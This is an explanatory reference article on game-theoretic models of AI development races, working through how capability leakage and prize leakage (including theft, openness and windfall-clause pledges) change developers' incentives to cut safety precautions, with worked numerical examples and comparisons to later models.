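# Leakage parameters in AI race models: how capability passing to rivals changes the incentive to cut safety

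## What is an AI race model, and what does leakage change in it?

An AI race model is a mathematical description of several developers who compete to build a powerful AI first. Each developer can gain speed by taking fewer safety precautions, but a careless winner can cause a disaster that harms everyone. Researchers in economics, philosophy and political science use these models to work out how much safety self-interested developers would give up, and how this depends on the number of competitors, the distance between them, what they know about one another and how much each minds losing.

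The simplest race models assume that a developer's capability stays with that developer. In practice, rivals can gain some of it when staff change employers, papers describe methods or intruders copy files. A leakage parameter sets how much of the leader's capability, or of the winner's prize, passes to rivals. Leakage that helps a rival catch up during the race makes the race closer, which pushes teams to cut safety. But if the loser can share in the result afterwards, winning is worth less, so teams have less reason to take risks for it.

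*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a small model in which both effects can be worked out. The Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford published it as a technical report, and a journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016. Many later race models start from this model, which a reader can solve with school algebra.

### The model

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and an upper limit μ (the capability range), with every value equally likely and each team's number independent of the others. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Its score is c − s, so adding one unit of safety lowers the score as much as losing one unit of capability. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

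The winning team's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster, because no other team's AI is used. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. When the winner's safety level is s, its expected payoff is therefore s, and each other team's is s(1 − e).

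Enmity, written e, is the amount a team loses when a rival builds a safe AI instead. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Cutting safety does more to help a team win when the capability range, μ, is small. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is the most it can gain by taking risks. If μ is 10, two teams will be more than three points apart on average, so cutting safety rarely changes their order and skill usually decides the race. If μ is 0.1, a team that gives up a tenth of full safety can catch any rival that keeps all of it.

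The model is heavily simplified. All teams feel the same enmity, a disaster hurts them all equally, and each team chooses its safety level once. Because of this single choice, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, call the model a static race and point out that it cannot address how teams watch and react to rivals. Armstrong and colleagues list refinements they left out, including vague knowledge of capabilities, unequal enmity and a race that unfolds over time.

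Armstrong and colleagues predict what the teams will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They suggest that real teams might reach it in small steps, each cutting a little safety in response to the others' cuts. They solve the model for three cases: no information, where teams know no one's capability, including their own; private information, where each team knows only its own; and public information, where every team knows everyone's. Leakage is easiest to study in the public information case.

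### When every team knows every capability

Call the most capable team the leader and the team ranked second the follower, and write Δ for the capability gap between them. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The follower starts Δ behind, so it can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, and winning can bring it no more than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays out of the fight when

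s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's expected payoff if it wins is s, so it wants the highest safety level that the follower will not undercut. That level is s = Δ/e, or full safety when the gap Δ is at least as large as the enmity e. Teams ranked third and lower would have to cut safety even further to win, so a level that deters the follower also deters them.

If the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The follower could win only with a safety level below 0.2, for a payoff below 0.2. Losing gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3 and get a higher payoff than the 0.25 from losing. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Both teams would prefer the leader to win with full safety, for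 payoffs of 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower, but the leader can't choose full safety without giving the follower an incentive to overtake.

Armstrong and colleagues state this result briefly and do not mention the other equilibria below it. In the same example, suppose the leader wins ties and the follower sets its safety level at 0.1. The leader does best at 0.3, because it would lose if it went any higher. The follower gets 0.15 by losing and would get less than 0.1 by winning, so neither has a reason to change. In this way, any safety level for the leader from Δ to Δ/e, here 0.2 to 0.4, can be an equilibrium.

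The lower equilibria depend on the follower making an odd choice of safety level, one at which winning would leave it worse off than losing. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominated because some other choice never does worse and sometimes does better. A follower that picks 0.2 instead of 0.1 gets the same payoff when the leader stays at 0.3 or below, and a higher payoff when the leader goes above that. This is a good reason to set the lower equilibria aside and use Δ/e. At exactly 0.2 the follower would still do slightly better with a slightly higher level, so strictly speaking, Δ/e is the value that the remaining equilibria approach as teams choose from a finer and finer grid of safety levels.

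The gap varies from race to race because capabilities are random. With n teams it averages μ/(n + 1), so the average chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) as long as μ is no larger than e. Adding teams raises this chance by narrowing the average gap at the top, and greater enmity raises it because the gap is divided by e.

### When teams know less

With no information, all teams choose the same safety level, s = μ/(en), again with a ceiling of 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more than a loss. The cut also increases the risk of disaster, but the team bears that extra risk only in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. With more teams, this fraction is smaller, so each team worries less about the risk it adds.

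With private information, a team of capability x chooses s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to the same ceiling. Capable teams expect to win, so they can be more careful. Weak teams are less careful, but this is dangerous only when all the teams are weak, because otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also give the overall probability of disaster in each regime. Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following.

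| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Doubling enmity in the first setting raises the risk in every regime, and Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity always reduces it. They suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, but they do not consider how sharing technology affects the gap.

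Adding teams raises the risk in every row of the table, but it can lower the risk under private information. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because five randomly drawn teams are very unlikely to all be weak.

Surprisingly, ignorance is always the safest regime in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, who treat this as an information hazard, a case in which true knowledge does harm. Whether private or public information is riskier depends on the setting. As μ grows, risk falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ under private information, because it takes n weak teams at once, but only in proportion to 1/μ under public information, because one close follower is enough. In a different model, of states racing for a dangerous military technology, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find public information less risky than private. Some states learn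 that they are far apart and compete less, though others learn that they are close and drop their precautions.

### Capability leakage and prize leakage

A leak can act before the race is over or after it, and the two cases enter the model at different places.

Capability leakage, written λ, is the share of each rival's gap to the leader that closes before the race is decided. A follower that began Δ behind ends up (1 − λ)Δ behind, so with a gap of 0.2 and λ = 0.25 the remaining gap is 0.15. At λ = 0 nothing leaks, and at λ = 1 all teams draw level. The leader keeps all its own capability. For example, an intruder might copy the leader's half-finished model from its servers, so that the follower can carry on from there. Capability leakage pushes the leader to cut safety because a smaller gap lowers Δ/e.

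Prize leakage, written φ, is the share of its loss that the loser recovers after the race. When the winner's AI is safe, a loser without leakage gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so its loss is e. With leakage, it gets 1 − e + φe. If enmity is 0.5 and φ is 0.4, the loser's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.7. For example, the winner might sell access to its AI, and a beaten rival might train a similar system on the answers. This recovery comes too late to change anyone's place in the race, but a team that expects it has less to fear from losing when it chooses its safety level.

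Copying may also cost the winner something, for instance by eating into its market. Two more quantities are needed to cover that case: the winner's value W, which is what a safe AI is worth to the team that built it, and the loser's value L, which is what it is worth to a team that did not. The follower's comparison then runs as before. Winning brings it at most (s − Δ)W and losing brings it sL, so it stays out when s ≤ ΔW/(W − L). The quantity

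e′ = (W − L)/W

has taken the place of enmity, and the leader's safety level is Δ/e′. This is the effective enmity. In the original model W is 1 and L is 1 − e, and e′ is simply e. With the numbers above and no cost to the winner, W = 1 and L = 0.7, so e′ is 0.3. If copying also pulled the winner's value down to 0.9, e′ would be about 0.22. Only the ratio of L to W matters. A leak that halved both would make all the teams poorer and leave their incentives exactly where they were.

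Effective enmity can replace enmity in all three regimes, because dividing every payoff by W turns the game back into the original one. Shrinking the gap accounts for capability leakage only in the public regime. The other two formulas depend on capabilities being spread evenly between 0 and μ, and leakage makes the spread uneven by moving rivals' capabilities closer to the leader's.

A single leak can be both capability leakage and prize leakage. Suppose a rival steals the leader's model a month before the race ends. The theft narrows the gap, which is capability leakage. If the copy is still useful after the race, the rival also owns something close to the winning AI, which is prize leakage. How much of each occurs depends on when the theft happens and how quickly the stolen model loses its value. A theft after the race ends can only be prize leakage. If the rival steals an early prototype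 that the finished AI makes worthless, the theft is only capability leakage. Because the proportions vary, λ and φ have to be separate numbers even when one event changes both.

Theft may also increase enmity between competitors. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an informal essay without a formal parameter, argues that spies tend to do this while reducing the leader's lead. If so, a stolen model raises the loss from losing the race by causing resentment, but also lowers it because the copy has value.

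### What has been published

No paper found by autumn 2026 adds a capability leakage parameter to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The algebra of prize leakage, however, was published under another name in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which studies a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. In their version, the winner donates a share τ of the prize to good causes, and a second parameter, donation enmity, measures how much less teams value those donations than keeping the money.

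Suppose teams pledge half the prize, donation enmity is 0.4 and ordinary enmity is 0.5. A safe AI is then worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.55 to a loser. Bova and colleagues show that the race proceeds as if enmity had fallen, here from 0.5 to about 0.31, which is also the gap between the two payoffs as a share of the winner's, (0.8 − 0.55)/0.8. If teams value the donations as highly as their own winnings, donation enmity is zero and τ has exactly the same effect as φ when copying costs the winner nothing. Teams promise donations in advance, whereas a leak usually happens against the winner's will, and the winner may spend money to stop it.

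The closest published analogue to complete capability leakage is a variant of the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. Labs in this model choose how much computing power to devote to capability research, while their safety effort is fixed. With immediate publication, all labs work from one shared frontier, so no lab can get ahead and the contest for the prize disappears. If labs delay publication, each has a head start on its own findings for that long, and part of the contest returns. Gan's labs slow down under full sharing, whereas a gap of zero in the public regime of the 2013 model leaves no safety at all. These results are compatible because one concerns the pace of research and the other precautions, but they show that the effect of sharing depends heavily on what the teams can choose.

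Other recent models touch on leakage without isolating it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race or pause. The loser of a safe race gets 1 minus the "winner's advantage", and that number includes any benefits that spill over to the loser, so a reader cannot vary the spill-over alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes an explicit transfer between rivals, but of safety knowledge. When the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the probability of catastrophe in a full-speed race falls from 99% to 94%. This kind of leak makes the follower's own AI less dangerous, which neither λ nor φ does directly.

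The same symbol can mean different things in these sources. Bova and colleagues use λ for the factor by which a pledge shrinks enmity, Gan uses it for the rate at which catastrophes occur, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses it for the speed of learning about safety. Roussel and colleagues use W for the winner's advantage, which corresponds to enmity, not to the winner's value.

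The definitions of λ and φ, the analysis of the lower equilibria, and every result that puts λ into the 2013 model or combines it with φ are original to this reference. They follow from the published payoffs by algebra that a reader can repeat, but no journal has reviewed them. The safety level Δ/e′ is better supported because Bova and colleagues derived its equivalent.

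## Why does a narrower capability gap push teams to cut safety?

A follower close behind the leader can overtake by giving up only a little safety, so the leader must lower its own safety level to make overtaking unattractive. Capability leakage does not change the payoffs and affects the incentive to cut safety only by narrowing the capability gap.

### How leakage enters the model

Write c_max for the leader's capability. After a leak, a team that started with capability c has

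c + λ(c_max − c) = (1 − λ)c + λc_max.

The term λc_max is the same for every team, including the leader, so it doesn't affect their ranking and only (1 − λ)c matters. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and λ is 0.5. After the leak they have 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. Subtracting the common 0.5 leaves 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, half of their original capabilities.

The original capabilities lie evenly between 0 and μ, so the scaled ones lie evenly between 0 and (1 − λ)μ. A race with leakage is therefore the original race with a smaller capability range, for any number of teams. The safety levels become:

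- no information: (1 − λ)μ/(en)
- private information, for a team of original capability x: (1 − λ)x/(en − e + 1)
- public information: (1 − λ)Δ/e

Each has a ceiling of 1, as before.

The earlier restriction to public information was too strict. Leakage makes the spread of capabilities uneven through the common term, which does not affect who wins. The formulas fail only when teams under private information know their post-leak capability instead of their pre-leak capability. Each team could then infer something about the leader's capability, which the original solution assumes it cannot do.

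In the running example, the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety level without leakage is 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the safety level falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

Both teams' expected payoffs halve, the leader's from 0.4 to 0.2 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.1. The follower is worse off despite receiving the capability because it still loses the race, and the winning AI is more dangerous.

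The next table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams with enmity 0.5 and a capability range of 2. The figures come from putting (1 − λ)μ into the risk formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Capability leakage (λ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Without leakage, public information is slightly riskier than private information. Private information is safer only when the capability range is wide, and leakage narrows that range, so by λ = 0.25 private information is riskier. With no information, leakage does not raise the risk until λ passes 0.5, after which the risk rises quickly.

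Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about the capability range, because the technology largely determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Their best suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which cutting safety brings little advantage. But if leakage has the same effect as a smaller range, the range teams face also depends on how well they keep their secrets, which is easier to change than the technology.

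### Leaks that the leader does not notice

In the public regime, everyone knows about the leak before choosing a safety level. In the example, such a leak halves the follower's payoff, so a follower that could choose would avoid it. The follower has a much stronger incentive to steal capability in secret.

Suppose the leader still believes the gap is 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.4, but the follower has secretly closed half the gap. The follower is now 0.1 behind, so it can win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning this way is worth almost 0.3 to the follower and losing is worth 0.2, so it overtakes. The chance of disaster is then about 70%, compared with 60% without a leak and 80% when both sides know about the leak.

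A small leak is more dangerous when the leader doesn't know about it. If λ is 0.1, a leader that knows about the leak lowers its safety level only from 0.4 to 0.36, and the chance of disaster is 64%. A leader that doesn't know stays at 0.4, but the follower overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.22, which raises the chance of disaster to 78%. The two cases are equally dangerous at λ = 1/3. With larger leaks, the leader's reaction to a known leak does more damage than its failure to react to a secret one. A leader that only suspects a theft would fall somewhere between the two cases, and the public regime does not cover its choice.

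### The slack of a large lead

When the gap is larger than enmity, the leader already chooses full safety and has some lead to spare. This spare lead, or slack, absorbs a certain amount of leakage. The leader stays at full safety as long as (1 − λ)Δ is at least e, so leakage does no harm until λ passes

1 − e/Δ.

With enmity of 0.5, the leader cuts safety only when the gap falls below 0.5. If the gap starts at 1, a leak that closes 40% of it leaves a gap of 0.6, and the leader stays fully safe. A leak that closes 75% leaves a gap of 0.25, and the leader's safety level drops to 0.5.

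Past the threshold, leakage lowers the safety level faster when the original gap is large. Each further 0.1 of leakage lowers it by 0.2 when the gap is 1, but by only 0.04 when the gap is 0.2, because the same share of a larger gap is more capability. A developer with a large lead could see no effect from several leaks and then a large effect from the next one.

Slack is common when the capability range is wide. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and a range of 2, the leader has a gap of at least 0.5 in 56% of races. Leakage of 0.5 cuts this to 25%. Higher enmity also reduces slack. At a gap of 1 and enmity of 1, the leader has no slack, so any leakage makes it less safe.

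The exact threshold depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Roussel and colleagues instead use a noisy contest. When neither side races, the stronger side's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead. If the lead is twice their measure of technological uncertainty, the stronger side wins about 88% of the time, and halving the lead reduces this to 73%. In such a contest, even a leak that stays within the slack lowers the leader's chance of winning.

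### Steady leakage and sudden theft

Staff moves and published papers close a gap gradually, but a single theft can close all of it or none. To compare them, we can assume that with probability p a theft closes the whole gap before the teams choose their safety levels, and that otherwise nothing leaks. Steady leakage with λ = p closes the same share of the gap on average.

If the theft succeeds, the teams are equally capable. Each would rather win than lose at any positive safety level, so they undercut each other until safety reaches zero. If the theft fails, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the capability gap divided by enmity, or 1 if the gap is larger than enmity. Expected safety is therefore (1 − p) times its level without theft, where p is the probability that the theft succeeds.

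When the lead is small, this is (1 − p)Δ/e, the same as under steady leakage. In the running example, a theft with a 50% chance of success gives either 0.4 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.2.

When the lead is large, theft lowers expected safety more than steady leakage does. With a gap of 1, enmity of 0.5 and p = 0.5, steady leakage leaves a gap of 0.5, which is still enough to keep the leader fully safe. Theft leaves the leader fully safe half the time and without any safety the other half, so expected safety is 0.5. A large lead can shrink somewhat without reducing safety, but losing all of it removes safety entirely. A failed theft doesn't offset this, because safety is already at its maximum.

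For the race in the table, with public information and averaged over the random capability gaps, an attempted theft with a 25% chance of success gives a 42% chance of disaster, compared with 30% for steady leakage of the same average size. When the theft has a 50% chance of success, the chance of disaster is 61%, compared with 42% for the equivalent steady leakage. If the capability range is no larger than enmity, no leader ever has slack, so the two kinds of leak are equally dangerous.

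### Openness and tight competition

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 model, later made a related, non-mathematical argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If developers release their source code and publish their algorithms promptly, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work close to the frontier. He expects this to make the last stage of the race tighter and to take two options away from the leader.

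One benefit of a large lead is that a developer can accept a handicap for safety. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or its developer might have to restrict what it can do. A leader far enough ahead can put up with these limits for a while, until it finds a better method or negotiates a wider agreement, but in a tight race it would lose its lead.

The 2013 model represents this claim well, since each point of safety lowers a team's score by one point. With enmity at 0.5, a leader with a gap of 0.2 can give up 0.4 points for safety and still win, because the follower also suffers from a disaster and prefers a fairly safe leader to a reckless win of its own. Against a rival that took no precautions, the leader could give up only 0.2 points and still win.

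Bostrom's point about computing power also implies a limit on λ. If knowledge accounts for 60% of the leader's capability gap and better hardware for the rest, publishing everything gives λ = 0.6, and the leader in the running example keeps a safety level of 0.16. Openness alone would bring safety to zero only if hardware and data contributed nothing to the gap.

He also argues that a large enough pool of competitors will probably contain at least one that is willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The original model has no such team, because all teams feel the same enmity. If enmity varies, each rival stays out only if the leader's safety level is at or below that rival's capability gap divided by its enmity, so the smallest of these values limits the leader. A weaker rival can set this limit if its enmity is high enough. For example, a follower that is 0.2 behind with enmity of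 0.4 stays out if the leader's safety level is at most 0.5. Adding a third team that is 0.3 behind with enmity of 0.9 lowers the limit to 0.33.

The effect of a leak also depends on its timing. Bostrom notes that if advanced AI is still far off, whatever developers publish now might have spread anyway by the final stage, so early openness could do little harm. In the model, a leak matters only if it closes a gap that would otherwise still be open when the race is decided.

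Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a similar claim about its own situation in *2028* (2026), a policy paper. The paper argues that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will probably feel more pressure to release models without first taking careful safety measures. It doesn't measure this pressure, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it uses the argument to ask for tighter controls on chip exports and on copying by its Chinese competitors.

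In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in its own safety policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, on the grounds that less careful rivals would take the lead. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company kept its existing safeguards but will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. This is close to a written rule that ties safety to slack. They also note that the older policy had an escape clause and that they had doubted Anthropic would ever pause, so the change may have affected the company's promises more than its actions.

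Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop states from stealing AI models, but it does not promise to adopt it alone. If other developers reason the same way, a narrow lead makes them less willing to pay for the security that would stop the lead from narrowing further.

### Pausing needs a model with time in it

Bostrom thinks a tight race also removes the option to pause. Some safety work may be possible only once the rest of the system is finished. If that work takes six months, a leader who is less than six months ahead has to choose between doing it and staying in front. The 2013 model can't represent this choice because it doesn't include time.

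*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The model has no leakage, but a leak that moved the rival forward would end this kind of pause sooner. The leak would not necessarily end restraint altogether, because firms with equal capability may pause together, which teams in the 2013 model never do.

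*Agreements Have a Clock* models leakage directly as a rate. The follower advances through its own research and also closes about 10.6% of its gap to the leader each month by absorbing the leader's knowledge. Converting this rate to a share, λ, requires knowing how long the race lasts. At that rate, a follower with no research of its own would close 47% of its gap to a halted leader in six months (λ = 0.47) and 72% in a year (λ = 0.72).

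In the paper's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops. Leakage contributes less as the gap closes, and the follower has to cover the last stretch with its own slower research. If the leakage rate is halved, the leader can pause for 15.2 months instead of 12. The chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 25% if the leader still pauses for twelve months, and to 18% if it uses the extra time. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, not from estimates, and they assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its development.

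Leakage therefore shortens a pause, as Bostrom expected, but a follower can pass a leader that has stopped only through its own research. When the paper keeps the follower six months behind and at the same starting speed, but lets it advance only by its own research, the follower catches up in six months instead of twelve. A pausing leader therefore has more time if its rival depends on leaks than if an equally distant rival does its own research.

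## When does leakage make winning worth less, and does that make teams safer?

Prize leakage, which reaches the loser only after the race, makes teams safer when it raises the loser's payoff as a share of the winner's. A leak that harms everyone also makes winning worth less, but it leads teams to take more risk.

### The follower's choice with any payoffs

Write s for the leader's safety level, Δ for the capability gap, and W and L for the value of a safe AI to the winner and to a loser. The follower in the model by Armstrong and colleagues then stays behind as long as

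s(W − L) ≤ ΔW.

The left side is what the follower would gain by swapping places with the leader at the same safety level. The right side is the expected loss from overtaking, which adds Δ to the chance of a disaster that would destroy a prize worth W. The highest safety level that satisfies the condition is Δ/e′, where e′ is the effective enmity, (W − L)/W.

The value of winning appears on both sides of the condition. A bigger prize gives the follower more reason to overtake, but also more to lose if a reckless win ends in disaster. So only the ratio of L to W affects safety.

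### Who gains and who loses from a leak

The table applies the formula to three hypothetical leaks in a race with a gap of 0.2. The leader's expected payoff is its safety level times W, and the follower's is the leader's safety level times L.

| Effect of the leak | W | L | e′ | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
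| Loser recovers half its loss | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 passes from winner to loser | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Both lose 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The loser might recover half its loss without making the winner worse off, for example by copying the AI and using it for medical research at home. In that case, the follower has much less reason to overtake, and the leader can double its safety level.

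If the copy takes customers from the winner, part of the prize goes to the rival. When the rival gets a tenth of it, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.54, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to the leader than the share it loses. The leader's payoff keeps rising until the transfer reaches a sixth of the prize. The leader is then fully safe, and the payoffs are 0.83 for the leader and 0.67 for the rival. Any larger transfer lowers the leader's payoff.

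Leakage harms both teams if the AI spreads to criminals or hostile states that use it against them. If this harm lowers each team's payoff by 0.2, the difference between winning and losing is still 0.5, so the follower wants to win as much as before. But a safe outcome is now worth only 0.8 to the winner, so the follower gives up less when it risks a disaster. The leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.32 with a harm of 0.2, and to 0.2 with a harm of 0.5. It can't go lower, because at 0.2, which equals its gap, the leader stays ahead even of a follower that takes no precautions.

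Real leaks probably mix these effects. A leak raises the leader's safety level only if it raises the ratio of L to W. When L starts at half of W, a leak that lowers both raises the safety level only if it lowers W by more than twice as much as it lowers L. If it lowers W by 0.2 and L by 0.1, the safety level stays at 0.4.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The next table gives the average chance for two teams with enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 0.5, when copying does not make winning worth less.

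| Prize leakage (φ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 76% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 70% | 23% |

Prize leakage does little to reduce risk under private information, when each team knows only its own capability. A team's safety level then never exceeds its capability, because any rival can score at least zero by dropping its precautions. With a capability range of 0.5, no team's safety level exceeds 0.5, however little it minds losing. Even as φ approaches 1, the risk stays at about 67%. Prize leakage reduces risk far more when teams know everyone's capabilities, or when they know none, including their own.

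### The same ratio in other models

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance a technology until the danger outweighs the profit. A firm keeps going as long as the percentage gain in its profit exceeds the rate at which disaster might strike. Multiplying all profits by the same factor therefore doesn't change the firm's decision, just as it has no effect in the formula for e′.

In one of the paper's examples, two firms sell the same product, and better technology lowers their costs. When the market-size parameter is 5, the leading firm stops after between 0.51 and 0.59 units of development. When it is 9, neither firm starts. Firms in the larger market already earn good profits, so another cost reduction raises those profits by a smaller percentage and a disaster destroys more. By the same logic, a leak that shrank the market for both firms would make them develop further before stopping.

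Roussel and colleagues let the cost of disaster exceed the value of winning, so disaster is no longer worth zero. Their "winner's advantage" is the difference between a safe win, worth 1, and a safe loss. If disaster costs C, a safe win is worth 1 + C more than a disaster, and the effective enmity is the winner's advantage divided by 1 + C. Their condition for two states to keep a mutual pause can be rearranged so that the winner's advantage and C appear only in this fraction.

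For equally capable states with little uncertainty about the technology, the pause holds if the fraction is below about 0.39. When the winner takes everything, this requires the states to believe that a disaster would cost at least about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth. If spill-overs reduce the winner's advantage to 0.7 times the value of a safe win, a disaster cost of 0.8 times that value is enough.

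A similar fraction matters in Gan's model, where labs choose only their speed. When the prize labs compete for falls from half to a quarter of everything they have at stake, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* supports only part of the pattern. Two players there choose when to deploy an AI whose value changes over time, and the player that deploys second gets a share S of the prize. Each deploys once leading is worth more than following. With investment cost I and a probability π that the AI is safe, this happens when the AI's value reaches

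I/((1 − 2S)π).

Giving the loser a quarter share doubles this threshold, and with an equal split neither player ever gains by going first. But harm that falls equally on both players, including the disaster itself, does not affect whether a player gains by going first. A leak that harmed both by the same amount would therefore leave their timing unchanged. In the 2013 model such a leak lowers safety, because overtaking means accepting more risk, while in this model the risk at a given moment is the same whoever deploys. Together, the models give better support for the benefit of compensating the loser than for the danger of shared harm.

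### The windfall clause

Since a leader can gain by giving part of its prize away, developers might agree to do so in advance. O'Keefe and others proposed such a pledge, the windfall clause, in 2020, and Bova and colleagues put it into the 2013 model. If the winner donates a share τ of the prize and donation enmity is d, the payoffs from a safe AI become

W = (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d) = 1 − τd
L = (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d).

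The donated part is worth the same to winner and loser, so the teams compete only for the part the winner keeps. The difference between the payoffs is (1 − τ)e, and Bova and colleagues find an effective enmity of

e′ = e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

In the earlier example, pledging half the prize lowers enmity from 0.5 to about 0.31. With a gap of 0.2, this raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.64.

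The clause works even if teams dislike the donations more than they dislike losing. With donation enmity of 0.8 and the same pledge, W falls from 1 to 0.6 and L from 0.5 to 0.35. A safe AI is then worth less to both the winner and the loser, but the ratio of L to W rises, so the safety level reaches 0.48.

A firm also needs a reason to sign. Bova and colleagues first suppose that firms decide whether to sign before they know their capabilities, then learn everyone's before choosing safety levels. With two firms, enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 2, their formulas give each firm an expected payoff of about 0.58 without a clause. If both pledge the whole prize, the race becomes fully safe and each firm gets 1 − d, where d is donation enmity, so signing is better for them when d is below about 0.4. With five firms, the expected payoff without a clause falls to about 0.33, and signing is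 better up to a donation enmity of about 0.67. Firms would then accept some donations that they like less than a rival's victory, because the race without a clause is so dangerous. To stop firms from free-riding on others' pledges, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs.

Firms that already know their capabilities can choose a smaller pledge. The leader does best with the smallest pledge that allows full safety, which is 71% of the prize when the gap is 0.2 and donation enmity is 0.4. The leader's expected payoff then rises from 0.4 to 0.71 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.57.

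Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to leave a clause after learning their capabilities, but their formulas support this only for close races. Suppose two firms have pledged everything and donation enmity is 0.4. The leader gets 0.6 under the clause and Δ/0.5 without it, where Δ is the capability gap, so it would do better without the clause whenever the gap exceeds 0.3. This happens in 72% of races when the capability range is 2, and in 16% when the range is 0.5. Leaders therefore want to leave when the clause is least needed, because they would keep a safety level above 0.6 without it.

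### How a leak differs from a pledge

A windfall clause moves money and leaves every team's capability alone, whereas a theft that compensates the loser may also have narrowed the gap.

A leak can also create a second dangerous AI. The 2013 model counts only the winner's safety level. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption and list it as a limitation, because a state that lost the race might still build its own system. Suppose the loser always runs a copy that has a separate 10% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. This cuts W and L in the same proportion, so the leader's safety level stays at the 0.8 in the table, but the chance that both systems are safe is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. That chance would stay above the original 0.4 as long as the copy's chance of causing a disaster was below 50%.

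A pledge to share the winnings depends on trust, because a winner that becomes powerful enough might disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. Bova and colleagues take this problem from the original proposal. Leaks can compensate the losers without the winner's good faith, but nobody knows in advance how much will leak. If security succeeds completely, this compensation disappears, which is one reason that better security might encourage racing.

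### What the loser must be able to do

A copy is worth nothing to a loser that can't run it. Suppose a working copy would recover half the follower's loss, but the follower has only a 50% chance of getting enough computing power to use it. Its expected recovery is then a quarter of the loss, so L is 0.625 and the leader's safety level is about 0.53, compared with 0.8 if the follower were certain to have the computing power.

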